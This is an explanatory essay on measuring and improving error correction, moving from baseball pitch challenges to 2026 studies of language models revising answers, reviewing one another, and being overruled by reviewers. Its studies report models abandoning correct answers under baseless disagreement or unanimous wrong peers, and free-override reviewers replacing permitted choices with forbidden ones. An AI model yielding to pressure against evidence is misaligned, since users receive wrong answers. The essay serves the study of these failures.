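In baseball, every challenge can be checked against the true answer. An umpire judges whether a pitch the batter didn't swing at passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate. In Major League Baseball's 2026 season, the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, and a camera system that tracks the ball decides. Each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge is wrong.

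This is close to the fee in Shavell's model, except that only those who turn out to be wrong pay it. Suppose a corrected call is worth *G* runs to a team, and keeping a challenge for later is worth *K* runs. A player who thinks the umpire was wrong with probability *p* should challenge when *pG* is larger than (1 − *p*)*K*, or

*p* > *K*/(*G* + *K*)

If a saved challenge is worth 0.1 runs, a player should be at least 50% sure before challenging a call worth 0.1 runs, but only 25% sure if the call is worth 0.3. On the last pitch of a game, a saved challenge is worth nothing, so even a small chance of success justifies using it. Players should therefore lose more challenges late in games, however accurate the umpire is.

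Schwartz's objection doesn't apply here, because the cameras measure where the ball went, and a challenge has no effect on that measurement.

In a hypothetical baseball game, the umpire calls 160 pitches and gets 150 right. The teams challenge four calls and win two. The reversal rate is 50%, but the umpire's error rate is about 6%, and eight of the ten mistakes stand. The league can calculate these figures, with small measurement errors, because cameras track every pitch, including unchallenged ones.

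### Re-judging a random sample

Most organisations don't have cameras that can settle every case, but they can have experts re-judge a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody appealed. To measure base accuracy, the sample has to include approvals as well as refusals, even though nobody had a reason to appeal the approvals. Medicare Advantage insurers fully approved 48.7 million requests in 2024. If 2% of those approvals were wrong, that would be about 970,000 errors, compared with about 530,000 if 13% of the refusals were wrong.

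The experts should not know what the original decision was or whether anyone appealed, since either could sway them. They should first see only what the original decision-maker saw, and then any documents that arrived later. This would separate errors of judgment from errors caused by missing documents, which call for different remedies.

The experts will also make mistakes, and the inspection formula from acceptance sampling can correct for these. Suppose they recognise 90% of wrong refusals and mistakenly judge 5% of correct refusals to be wrong. If they report that 13% of refusals are wrong, the true figure is (13 − 5)/(90 − 5), or about 9.4%. An organisation can roughly gauge its experts' reliability by giving the same cases to two of them separately, although experts who tend to make the same mistakes will agree even when they are wrong.

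A sample doesn't have to be huge. If 13% of refusals are wrong, a simple random sample of 250 will usually give an estimate within about four percentage points of that, and a sample of about 1,100 will usually come within two. Sampling appealed and unappealed refusals separately and then weighting the results can be more informative. If the experts find that 70% of appealed refusals and 8% of unappealed ones were wrong, and people appeal 11.5% of refusals, the overall error rate is 0.115 × 70% + 0.885 × 8%, or about 15%.

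The organisation can use the same sample to test its reviewers by mixing cases the experts have already judged into the reviewers' normal work, without telling them which ones. It can then estimate the reviewers' recovery and harm rates by comparing their answers with the experts'.

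## What happens to correct answers when a model reconsiders them

Researchers can measure recovery and harm rates much more easily for a language model than for a judge, because they can give the model thousands of questions with known answers and ask it to reconsider each one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models often did worse when they rechecked their reasoning without new information. Several studies from 2026 count how many right answers this rechecking makes wrong and how many wrong ones it corrects.

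### Asking a model to check its own answer

Zhang asked 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to answer questions from three tests and then reconsider their answers. BoolQ contains yes/no questions about a passage, GSM8K has school arithmetic problems, and Corr2Cause has questions about whether a set of correlations supports a claim about causes. Accepting every revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models with results on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

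The full counts for four of these cases give the following rates:

| Model and test | Base accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |

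The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. But the larger model lost accuracy, while the smaller one gained 25.5 points because it started with 1,089 wrong answers and only 230 right ones. At the same two rates, it would have lost about eight points if its initial accuracy had been 80%.

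A starting score of 17.4% is very low for school arithmetic. Zhang's scoring counts unreadable answers as wrong, so some of the first answers may have failed only because of their format. A second attempt that fixes the format then looks like a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found this in a large model, Hy3, whose score on 200 GSM8K questions rose by eight points after it reconsidered. Hy3 hadn't changed its answer to any of the questions where the scoring program could read both attempts.

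Format problems can also exaggerate the harm. In Zhang's results, Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, which is worse than guessing on yes/no questions. Either the model reversed most of its right answers or the scoring program couldn't read many of its new answers.

### Never revising, always revising, or using a gate

Even when reconsidering lowers accuracy overall, some revisions are worth keeping. Zhang therefore compared a learned gate with never revising and always revising. The gate is a small statistical model that predicts from the first answer whether a revision would help, using signals such as how confident the answering model was and whether its answer had the right format. If the gate predicts no benefit, the first answer stands and the operator saves the cost of a second one.

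| Model and test | Never revise | Always revise | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate turned a loss of more than eight points into a gain of about five, letting through 276 recoveries and 106 wrongful reversals. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the gate lost the entire 27.6-point gain that always revising would have produced. Most gates made much less difference than these two. The median gain over never revising was half a point on BoolQ and less on the other tests.

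An operator could also try all three policies in advance and pick one for each model and task. Zhang's records include 82 such choices, and in 10 of them the chosen policy did worse than never revising.

Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. The surviving records don't always show that a gate was tested on different questions from those it was trained on, and a gate tested on its own training questions would look better than it is. Zhang could recheck the before-and-after answers question by question in only two cases. The gates also need training questions with known answers, and Zhang didn't test whether a gate trained on one task works on another.

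*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) applies the same idea while the model is still writing. A detector monitors the model's reasoning and triggers a correction only when it flags an error. Across three models, accuracy rose by 6.0 to 10.2 points among the flagged answers and showed no clear change among the rest. The models wrote only 6% to 7% more text.

### When another assistant disagrees

Models also reconsider because a person or another model has disagreed with them. Tang and Lin gave five models 1,989 yes/no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. They saved each model's first answer, then asked it to reconsider under three separate conditions. One prompt only asked for another look, another added that a different assistant had given the opposite answer, and the last also described that assistant as a specialist in the subject. The other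 assistant gave no reasons, so the model learned nothing new about the question itself.

All five models lost accuracy when the supposed specialist disagreed:

| Model | Base accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 26.1% | 23.3% | −16.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 28.2% | 16.9% | −11.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 22.6% | 10.2% | −6.8 |
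| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 62.0% | 15.5% | −2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.7% | 65.6% | 11.4% | −1.9 |

Every model was more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, but none was selective enough to avoid losing accuracy overall. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. The two small open-weight models lost the least accuracy because they abandoned most of their wrong answers.

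These losses probably overstate what would happen with a real reviewer. The other assistant in the experiment disagreed with every answer, right or wrong, so its disagreement was no evidence of an error, but the models couldn't know that. Suppose a real reviewer disagreed with 10% of Claude Sonnet 4's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and the model gave way at the rates in the table. Over 1,000 questions, it would abandon about 20 right answers and correct about 31 wrong ones, so accuracy would rise by about one point.

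The "specialist" label explains only part of the losses. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 22.0% of its right answers even when the prompt said nothing about the other assistant's expertise. The label lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 5.2 points compared with anonymous disagreement. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy by 2.4 points, because Gemini abandoned fewer right answers when the other assistant was labeled a specialist.

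The prompts also contained different amounts of filler text, which could have affected these comparisons. Tang and Lin therefore ran a cleaner test on about 250 questions, giving the anonymous assistant and the specialist the same two-sentence argument. In three commercial models, the specialist label raised the share of reversed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points.

An argument can make an accurate model much less accurate. When the specialist gave one, GPT-4o-mini corrected 70.0% of its errors but abandoned 27.7% of its right answers. Because 91.8% of its first answers were right, it abandoned more right answers than it corrected errors, and its accuracy fell by 19.7 percentage points.

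Tang and Lin also tried adding an evidence gate to the prompt, which told the model to revise only if the excerpt itself supported the change. When the specialist gave no argument, the gate cut wrongful reversals across three commercial models from 171 to 76, while recoveries rose from 39 to 45. Revision still lost more correct answers than it gained, but the net loss fell from 132 to 31.

This gate depends on the model following the instruction, because nobody checked whether the excerpt supported each change. It also helped less when the other assistant gave an argument. In those cases, Claude Sonnet 4 moved to a wrong answer 20.2% of the time with the gate and 24.7% without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and four newer models showed no significant improvement.

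### When several peers agree

In systems with several AI agents, a model may see many other answers before settling on its own. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open-weight models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answers of six invented peers. When three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. They abandoned 62.9% of their right answers when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, but corrected only 51.5% of their wrong answers when all six gave the right one.

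Qu and Fu base their title on the difference between those two increases, 47 points and 19 points. But the comparison exaggerates the asymmetry, because the mixed group already favoured the right answer by three votes to one over any wrong option. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group almost every time, giving up 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. The questions a model gets wrong at first are also likely to be harder, as Qu and colleagues point out, so the right answer may seem less convincing even when everyone gives it.

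When a model's answer was already wrong, unanimous wrong peers also led it to adopt their error in 56.8% of cases. Agreement after such a discussion is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct. If six agents started with different wrong answers and ended with the same one, someone who saw only the final answers might mistake them for six independent confirmations.

Asking the models to reflect once more after seeing their peers' answers made them less likely to follow those peers, whether the peers were right or wrong. When the peers were unanimously wrong, the harm rate fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, but when they were unanimously right, the recovery rate also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%. The models often went back to their first answers.

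### Telling a model that its answer is wrong

When a model fails to correct an error, it may have missed the error or it may not have found the right answer. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by telling models whether each first answer was right or wrong, without revealing the right answer. The models no longer had to detect their errors, so any errors that remained were failures to find the right answer.

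The test used four-option maths questions, so guessing among the other three answers would correct a third of the errors.

| Model | Errors corrected after being told |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Mistral Large | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 16.8% |

When told that an answer was wrong, GPT-4o did no better than guessing. Mistral Large and Llama did worse, so they must often have repeated the rejected answer or chosen another tempting wrong one. But the models kept right answers at least 97% of the time once the prompt had confirmed them.

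Without the signal, the models showed some ability to detect errors, since they changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. But their accuracy hardly changed. Tao and colleagues also compared reconsidering an answer with answering the question again from scratch. They tested five models on two tests with definite answers and found no significant difference in eight of the ten comparisons. The other two were both for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did better on one test and worse on the other.

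Tao and colleagues conclude that a model can't become less uncertain about the right answer by reconsidering without outside information. That seems too strong. The answer to an arithmetic problem follows from the question, so a model that has made a slip can find the right answer by doing more work. But a fresh attempt is also more work, so a test of whether reviewing helps should compare reviewing the first answer with answering again from scratch.

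Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found similar problems with repair in mathematics and science questions. They had five models each review their own answers and also debate in groups of three copies of the same model. Between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong after the change, depending on the model, test and method. They counted every changed answer as a detected error, although a model may have just worked through the problem again and reached a different result.

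Accuracy can rise even when most attempts to fix answers fail. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated competition maths problems, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, but accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. When a small Llama model debated GSM8K problems, accuracy fell from 42% to 33%. Nilayam and colleagues state that under 2% of changes started from a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with this fall because accuracy can fall only if right answers are lost. Their count of changes excludes unreadable answers, which may explain part of the fall.

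A model can also repair an error without detecting it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. The Claude model probably fixed many of its errors by solving the problems again. The detection rate times the repair rate therefore equals the recovery rate only if the reviewer leaves unflagged answers alone.

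More specific feedback can make it much easier for a model to fix its errors. *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 30 tasks that involved writing search patterns for text. The model solved five tasks with a single attempt, eight when asked to correct itself over several turns, and seven when told only how many hidden tests had failed. It solved 27 when shown specific pieces of text that its pattern had wrongly matched or missed. The difference is large, although 30 tasks is a small sample.

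### Why results differ by task, prompt and base accuracy

In some tasks, a model can check its work without help. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, it can compare its guess with the clues it has already received. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested fairly recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, on Wordle, Hangman and exam questions. Self-correction improved the pooled results on every test, which is good evidence that it can work. Gains were smaller for Gemini Pro, perhaps because it had fewer errors to fix.

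Matters of judgment are harder to check. Tao and colleagues asked models to read film reviews and guess each reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. All five models had larger squared errors after reconsidering, by 5% to 29%. Human annotators given the same instructions reduced theirs by about 18% on average.

Part of the models' loss came from the prompt to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. With a neutral prompt to revise only if they found a specific error, they changed far fewer ratings, and the loss shrank but didn't disappear.

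Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for reconsidering the same BoolQ answers. Some encouraged the models to keep their first answer, one was neutral, and others pushed them to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral instruction lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to switch added more reversals of correct answers than corrections of wrong ones.

A model's initial accuracy also matters, partly because the errors a more accurate model makes may be harder to fix. The most accurate model in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a DeepSeek model that was right 94% of the time, corrected only 16.7% of its errors. At those rates, reconsidering would lower the model's accuracy if it made more than about 1.1% of the correct answers wrong.

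### Tests on newer and stronger models

Most of these experiments used small or older models. None of Zhang's was a leading commercial system, and the largest had 123 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. But Tao and colleagues repeated their maths test with two newer models and again found small losses. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

Tang and Lin tested four more recent models on 250 questions. When the supposed specialist disagreed, GPT-5.6 Terra lost 8.8 points, Grok 4.5 lost 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 2.7. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 0.4 points and was the only model above the break-even ratio.

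That gain comes from four recoveries and three wrongful reversals among 249 answers. The true harm rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 4%, and at this sample's recovery rate, a harm rate above about 1.8% would lower accuracy. The clearer result is that Claude Opus 4.8 changed no more answers when the specialist disagreed than when the prompt only asked it to reconsider. It resisted baseless disagreement well, but the test doesn't show how it would respond to a reviewer who was usually right.

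*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, on a harder kind of decision. Each model had to choose the fastest of four designs for a system that runs language models. It could consult a simulator that predicts each design's performance, but the researchers had changed one of the simulator's calculations. The simulator still recommended the fastest design in half of the 58 problems, so a model that always followed its recommendation would score 50%.

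After each choice, the researchers asked the model to review it and name any flaw in the simulator that mattered. The model received no new evidence, but it could open files it had skipped. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did nearly as well after this review as with an accurate simulator. Even the strongest models sometimes rejected a sound recommendation at first, and the review helped them return to it.

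For several other models, the review introduced new errors. Often it mainly shifted a model's mistakes between sound and unsound recommendations, without much improving its choices overall. Some models also identified the simulator's flaw but still chose the wrong design, because they misjudged whether the flaw affected the choice. Hwang and colleagues made half of the recommendations wrong, so these results don't measure how often the same models would overturn correct answers in routine work, where nearly all their first answers may be correct.

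## Which model should review another model's output

A developer who can't rely on a model to check its own answers can give the job to another model, a stronger one, or the same model in a new session. A reviewer that rejects everything catches every error, so the useful comparison is how many errors each reviewer catches for every correct output it rejects.

### One set of solutions, three reviewers

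*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, by Faizan Tanveer, compared three reviewers on the same set of solutions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first solved 100 olympiad maths problems with numerical answers, once each. Gemini itself and two other reviewers then judged every solution without seeing the correct answers. They either accepted it or rejected it with a written critique, and Gemini revised each rejected solution once. When Gemini reviewed its own solutions, it rejected 18 of the 52 right answers.

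The reviewers were Gemini itself, a mid-sized model from another family called gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Recoveries | Wrongful reversals | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini (self-review) | 41 (85%) | 18 (35%) | 9 | 3 | 58% |
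| gpt-oss-20b | 27 (56%) | 1 (2%) | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 (4%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Self-review caught the most errors, but it rejected one right answer for every 2.3 errors it caught. The model from another family caught 27 errors and rejected one right answer. Its 12-point gain is too large to attribute to chance, but self-review's six-point gain could be due to chance. Using Llama as the reviewer doubled the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) and changed no answers.

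Self-review caused only three wrongful reversals because Gemini repeated its correct answer in 15 of the 18 cases where the reviewer wrongly rejected it. In one of the three reversals, the reviewer misapplied a fact about triangles to reject a correct count of 17, and Gemini changed it to 7. If Gemini had changed all 18 answers to wrong ones and still corrected nine errors, accuracy would have fallen to 43%. The same reviewer could therefore do much more damage with a solver that changes its answer more often when challenged, or in a system that discards whatever the reviewer rejects.

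This was a small pilot with one solver, one kind of problem and one round of revision. The difference between 58% and 64% could be due to chance. A usage limit also cut off 16 of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted them as acceptances, so the results may leave out some false rejections and some caught errors.

The reviewer wrongly reversed none of the 52 right answers, but its true harm rate could still be as high as about 6%. That matters little when the solver is right half the time. But if the solver were right 95% of the time, a reviewer with this recovery rate (25%) would lower accuracy once its harm rate passed 1.3%, and the pilot is too small to rule out a rate that high.

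### Moving the bar or improving the reviewer

A reviewer can reject fewer correct answers by requiring more evidence before rejecting an answer, or by getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that the reviewer finds some amount of evidence of an error in each answer, and rejects the answer if that evidence exceeds a threshold.

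Let *H* be the share of wrong answers that the reviewer rejects and *F* the share of right answers that it rejects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. *d*′ measures how well the reviewer separates wrong answers from right ones, and *c* measures its bias toward accepting or rejecting answers. A reviewer with a positive *c* tends to accept.

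In the olympiad experiment, *d*′ was about 1.45 when Gemini reviewed its own answers and 2.23 when gpt-oss-20b reviewed them, and *c* was −0.33 and 0.96 respectively. The model from another family was therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it needed stronger evidence to reject an answer. If Gemini had raised its threshold until it rejected only 2% of right answers, it would have caught about 27% of errors, under half of what gpt-oss-20b caught. However, the *d*′ for gpt-oss-20b is uncertain because it depends on a single false rejection. With three false rejections, it would have been 1.73.

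Changing the review step can alter how often a reviewer rejects work without improving its ability to tell good work from bad. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested models that checked software agents' planned steps before the agents carried them out. It found that showing the models more steps at once made them reject more plans, both good and bad, without separating the two any better.

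Suppose a new prompt raises the share of errors a reviewer catches from 60% to 80%, but also raises false rejections from 10% to 24%. The reviewer's *d*′ is still about 1.5, so it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If 950 of 1,000 answers are right, it catches ten more errors and rejects 133 more right answers. That could be worthwhile if a missed error is very harmful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that an accuracy score alone can't show whether a reviewer has become better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones or just rejects more answers.

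### A stronger reviewer

The reviewer from another family may have helped because it was better at maths. Tanveer doesn't report how many of the problems it could solve alone. If it could solve more than 64, the developer would have done better to have it solve the problems itself and skip the review.

*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) compares review with the stronger model answering alone, using 48 pairs of open-weight models and questions on maths, general knowledge, programming and reasoning. Each model in a pair reviewed the other's answers and wrote the final ones, giving 96 combinations. Review beat the stronger model in only nine of them. When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's maths answers, accuracy rose by 33.2 points, but Qwen3-8B scored another 6.4 points higher when it answered alone.

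The reviewers often followed the answer they had just read. When the first model got a question wrong that the reviewer could solve on its own, the reviewed answer was right only 40% of the time for stronger reviewers and 17% for weaker ones. One question was how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors, which requires counting the primes up to 31. Llama left out 31 and answered 10. Qwen correctly answered 11 on its own, but as a reviewer it copied Llama's list and answered 10.

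Weaker reviewers significantly lowered accuracy in 22 of 48 combinations, but they produced eight of the nine successes. Among pairs of similar ability, weaker reviewers that helped kept 92% of the right answers that only the first model could find, while harmful ones kept 72%. The helpful reviewers contributed their own right answers no more often than the harmful ones.

The second model was more useful when it answered the question separately than when it reviewed the first model's answer. Zhang and Shrestha trained a small statistical model to choose between the two answers using features such as confidence and length. This method was 4.2 points more accurate than having the stronger model review the weaker one and 2.7 points more accurate than having the weaker model review the stronger one, and it cost less. But it was only 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone, and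 it needs training questions with known answers.

None of these models had more than 72 billion parameters, and most ran without extended reasoning. Zhang and Shrestha cite one similar result from stronger coding systems. Claude's review raised Codex's pass rate from 71.6% to 89.7%, but Claude alone reached 91.4%.

### The same model in a new session

Opening a new session is simpler than adding another model, and it stops the reviewer from seeing the conversation that produced the work. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with 30 pieces of work in Korean: Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, and each contained five planted errors. The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

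| Review by the same model | Planted errors found per review | False findings per review |
|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| New session, with the original request | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Original session, one review | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Original session, second review | 1.1 | 4.4 |

The new session with only the work ranked first only in the first run, which was also the only run that Song had tested for significance. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Song wrongly claimed that it ranked first in all three runs. Song also excluded one run of the single review in the original session because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, so those findings may not have been the model's own output.

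After these corrections, the new session was still significantly better than a second review in the original session, although the two performed equally well in the third run. It was no longer significantly better than a single review in the original session, or than a new session that included the request. Both of those differences would have been significant if the doubtful run had been left in.

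Language may also have affected the comparison. The new-session reviews were in English and the original-session reviews were in Korean, and the scoring program compared findings with Korean descriptions of the errors. The results support using a new session for a second review, but they don't show that reviewing in a new session works better than a single review in the original one.

### A model from another developer

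*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused these reviews and added 540 by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a total of 900. The new models reviewed each piece of work three times with the original request and three times without it. Song excluded the doubtful run, 14 failed calls and 26 sessions whose severity labels couldn't be matched to findings, then compared how the two groups labelled their findings.

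| | Same model | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 306 | 524 |
| Planted errors found | 374 (1.2 per session) | 771 (1.5 per session) |
| False findings | 1,106 (3.6 per session) | 1,988 (3.8 per session) |
| True findings labelled major or critical | 54.5% | 70.0% |
| False findings labelled major or critical | 28.2% | 54.7% |

The other models found twice as many planted errors in total, but mostly because they had more sessions. For each planted error found, they made 2.6 false findings, compared with 3.0 for the same model. Song counted any finding that didn't match a planted error as false, so some of these may be real defects. Others, such as claims that a real tool or feature doesn't exist, seem to reflect gaps in the reviewer's knowledge.

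The other models labelled more of their findings major or critical, whether or not the findings were true. Among findings with those labels, about 40% of the same model's matched planted errors, compared with 33% of the other models'. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that two reviewers use "critical" in the same way.

The choice of reviewer mattered more than whether it came from another developer. GPT-5.4 found 38% to 40% of the planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash found only 20% to 24%, less than the 27% Claude found when given only the work in a new session.

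Combining reviews by Claude and GPT-5.4 looked more promising, though much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. In the first run, two new-session reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors, while one review by each model found 85. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that could be chance.

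### When models make the same mistakes

A second model can correct an error only if it doesn't make the same one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models and found that a model generally brought larger gains when it checked answers from another model family than when it checked its own. The gains were smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they or closely related models had written.

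*Verification Mirage* (2026) also reports that models favoured their own wrong answers to questions about medical images, even though the researchers hid which model had written each answer. But models aren't always most lenient with their own work. Gemini rejected too many of its own right answers in the olympiad experiment, and in *Hard2Verify* (2025) GPT-5 was better at spotting its own maths errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

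Choosing a reviewer from another developer doesn't ensure that it will make different errors from the model it reviews. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Across all six leading models in the study, the correlation was about 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and smaller open-weight ones was only 0.07.

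If two models each err at rate *e* and their errors have correlation ρ, then when the first makes a mistake, the second makes it too with probability *e* + ρ(1 − *e*). With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, that is about 60%, compared with 8% if the errors were independent.

Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models provided about as much independent information as two, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often pick the same option, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models do so more often. A tempting wrong option can produce some of this agreement, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares the agreement between models with how often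 other models choose that option.

A small open-weight reviewer's errors are nearly unrelated to those of a leading model, but it makes many more of them, so these results do not necessarily favour it. The table applies the rounded averages from Hossain and colleagues to a first model that is right 92% of the time on two-way choices.

| Second model | Accuracy | Error correlation | First model's errors it disputes | First model's right answers it disputes | Chance that the first model is wrong when they disagree |
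|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 92% | 0.56 | 40% | 3.5% | 50% |
| Small open-weight model | 66% | 0.07 | 55% | 33% | 13% |

The small model disputes more of the errors than the leading model does, but it also disputes a third of the right answers, so most of its objections are wrong. Half of the leading model's objections are correct, so letting it overrule the first model every time would leave accuracy unchanged. Its objections would still be a good way to choose answers to check more closely, since they would cover about 6.5% of the answers and half of those would be wrong.

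These calculations assume that the second model answers before it sees the first model's choice. A reviewer that sees the choice first may follow it, as Zhang and Shrestha found, and so dispute fewer errors than its independent answers would suggest.

A second model's errors are therefore independent enough to help when the share of the first model's errors it disputes, divided by the share of the first model's right answers it disputes, exceeds the break-even ratio. When a question has more than two possible answers, the second model must also supply the right one. A developer can estimate both shares by running the two models on questions with known answers, but the test must include enough errors, and a model that is right 92% of the time will make only about 24 errors in 300 questions.

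## When an AI reviewer's verdict should replace the output

A developer who has chosen a reviewing model still has to decide what happens when it flags an output. Suppose one model answers customers' questions about a warranty and another checks each answer before it goes out. When the reviewer flags an answer, the company could send the reviewer's revised version, hold the answer back, or ask an employee to look at it. This choice can determine whether the same reviews improve the service or damage it.

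| Rule | What happens when the reviewer objects | What a mistaken objection does |
|---|---|---|
| Comment only | Somebody else reads the objection and decides | Wastes the reader's time, or persuades them to spoil a right output |
| Send back | The first model tries again | May lead the first model to abandon a right output |
| Replace freely | The reviewer's version goes out | Puts a wrong output in place of a right one |
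| Replace with checked evidence | The reviewer's version goes out if its evidence passes a check | Usually nothing, because the evidence fails the check |
| Block only | Nothing goes out | Deprives the user of a right output |
| Escalate | Another reviewer decides | Costs time, and does harm if the next reviewer is also wrong |

Requiring checked evidence before replacing an output is an evidence gate, like the English rule that allows some retrials only on new and compelling evidence. All six rules are meant for ordinary mistakes, and a model that worked against its overseers would require other safeguards.

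### The same reviews under two rules

In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) compared free replacement with an evidence gate by applying both to the same reviews. Each task involved seven possible policies and seven imaginary people, each of whom had a preferred position. The chosen policy had to lie within a set distance of one protected person's position. Among the policies that met this rule, the best was the one with the smallest total distance from all seven people's positions.

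Ali gave two fairly small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, three proposals to review for each of 96 tasks: the best permitted policy, one that broke the rule, and one that obeyed the rule but wasn't the best. For each of the 288 proposals, both models filled in a form with the relevant distances, a judgment on whether the proposal broke the rule, and a recommended policy.

Under free override, the reviewer's recommendation became final whenever software could read the form. Under the gate, it became final only if a program confirmed from the task data that the proposal broke the rule and the recommendation didn't. Because both methods used the same forms, a difference in reviewing skill can't explain the results.

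Ali repeated the test with portfolios of public projects. The best portfolio was the one with the highest public benefit among those that stayed within a budget and served enough of a protected group.

| Tasks and reviewer | Right proposals that free override spoiled (of 96) | Suboptimal proposals that free override made optimal (of 96) | Optimal repairs of violations that the gate lost (net, of 96) |
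|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen | 85 | 2 | 0 |
| Policies, Mistral | 85 | 6 | 0 |
| Portfolios, Qwen | 57 | 49 (51.0%) | 2 |
| Portfolios, Mistral | 39 | 84 (87.5%) | 0 |

The gate spoiled no correct proposals and kept nearly all the repairs of violations, but it made none of the improvements in the middle column. Part of this follows from the gate's design, since a gate that opens only for violations can't change a proposal that obeys the rule. The experiment measured how much that restriction helps and hurts.

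When reviewers could override freely, they also replaced some permitted choices with forbidden ones. In the portfolio tests, with equal numbers of the three kinds of proposal, the share of final decisions that obeyed the rules was 28.5 percentage points higher with the gate when Qwen reviewed and 4.2 points higher when Mistral did.

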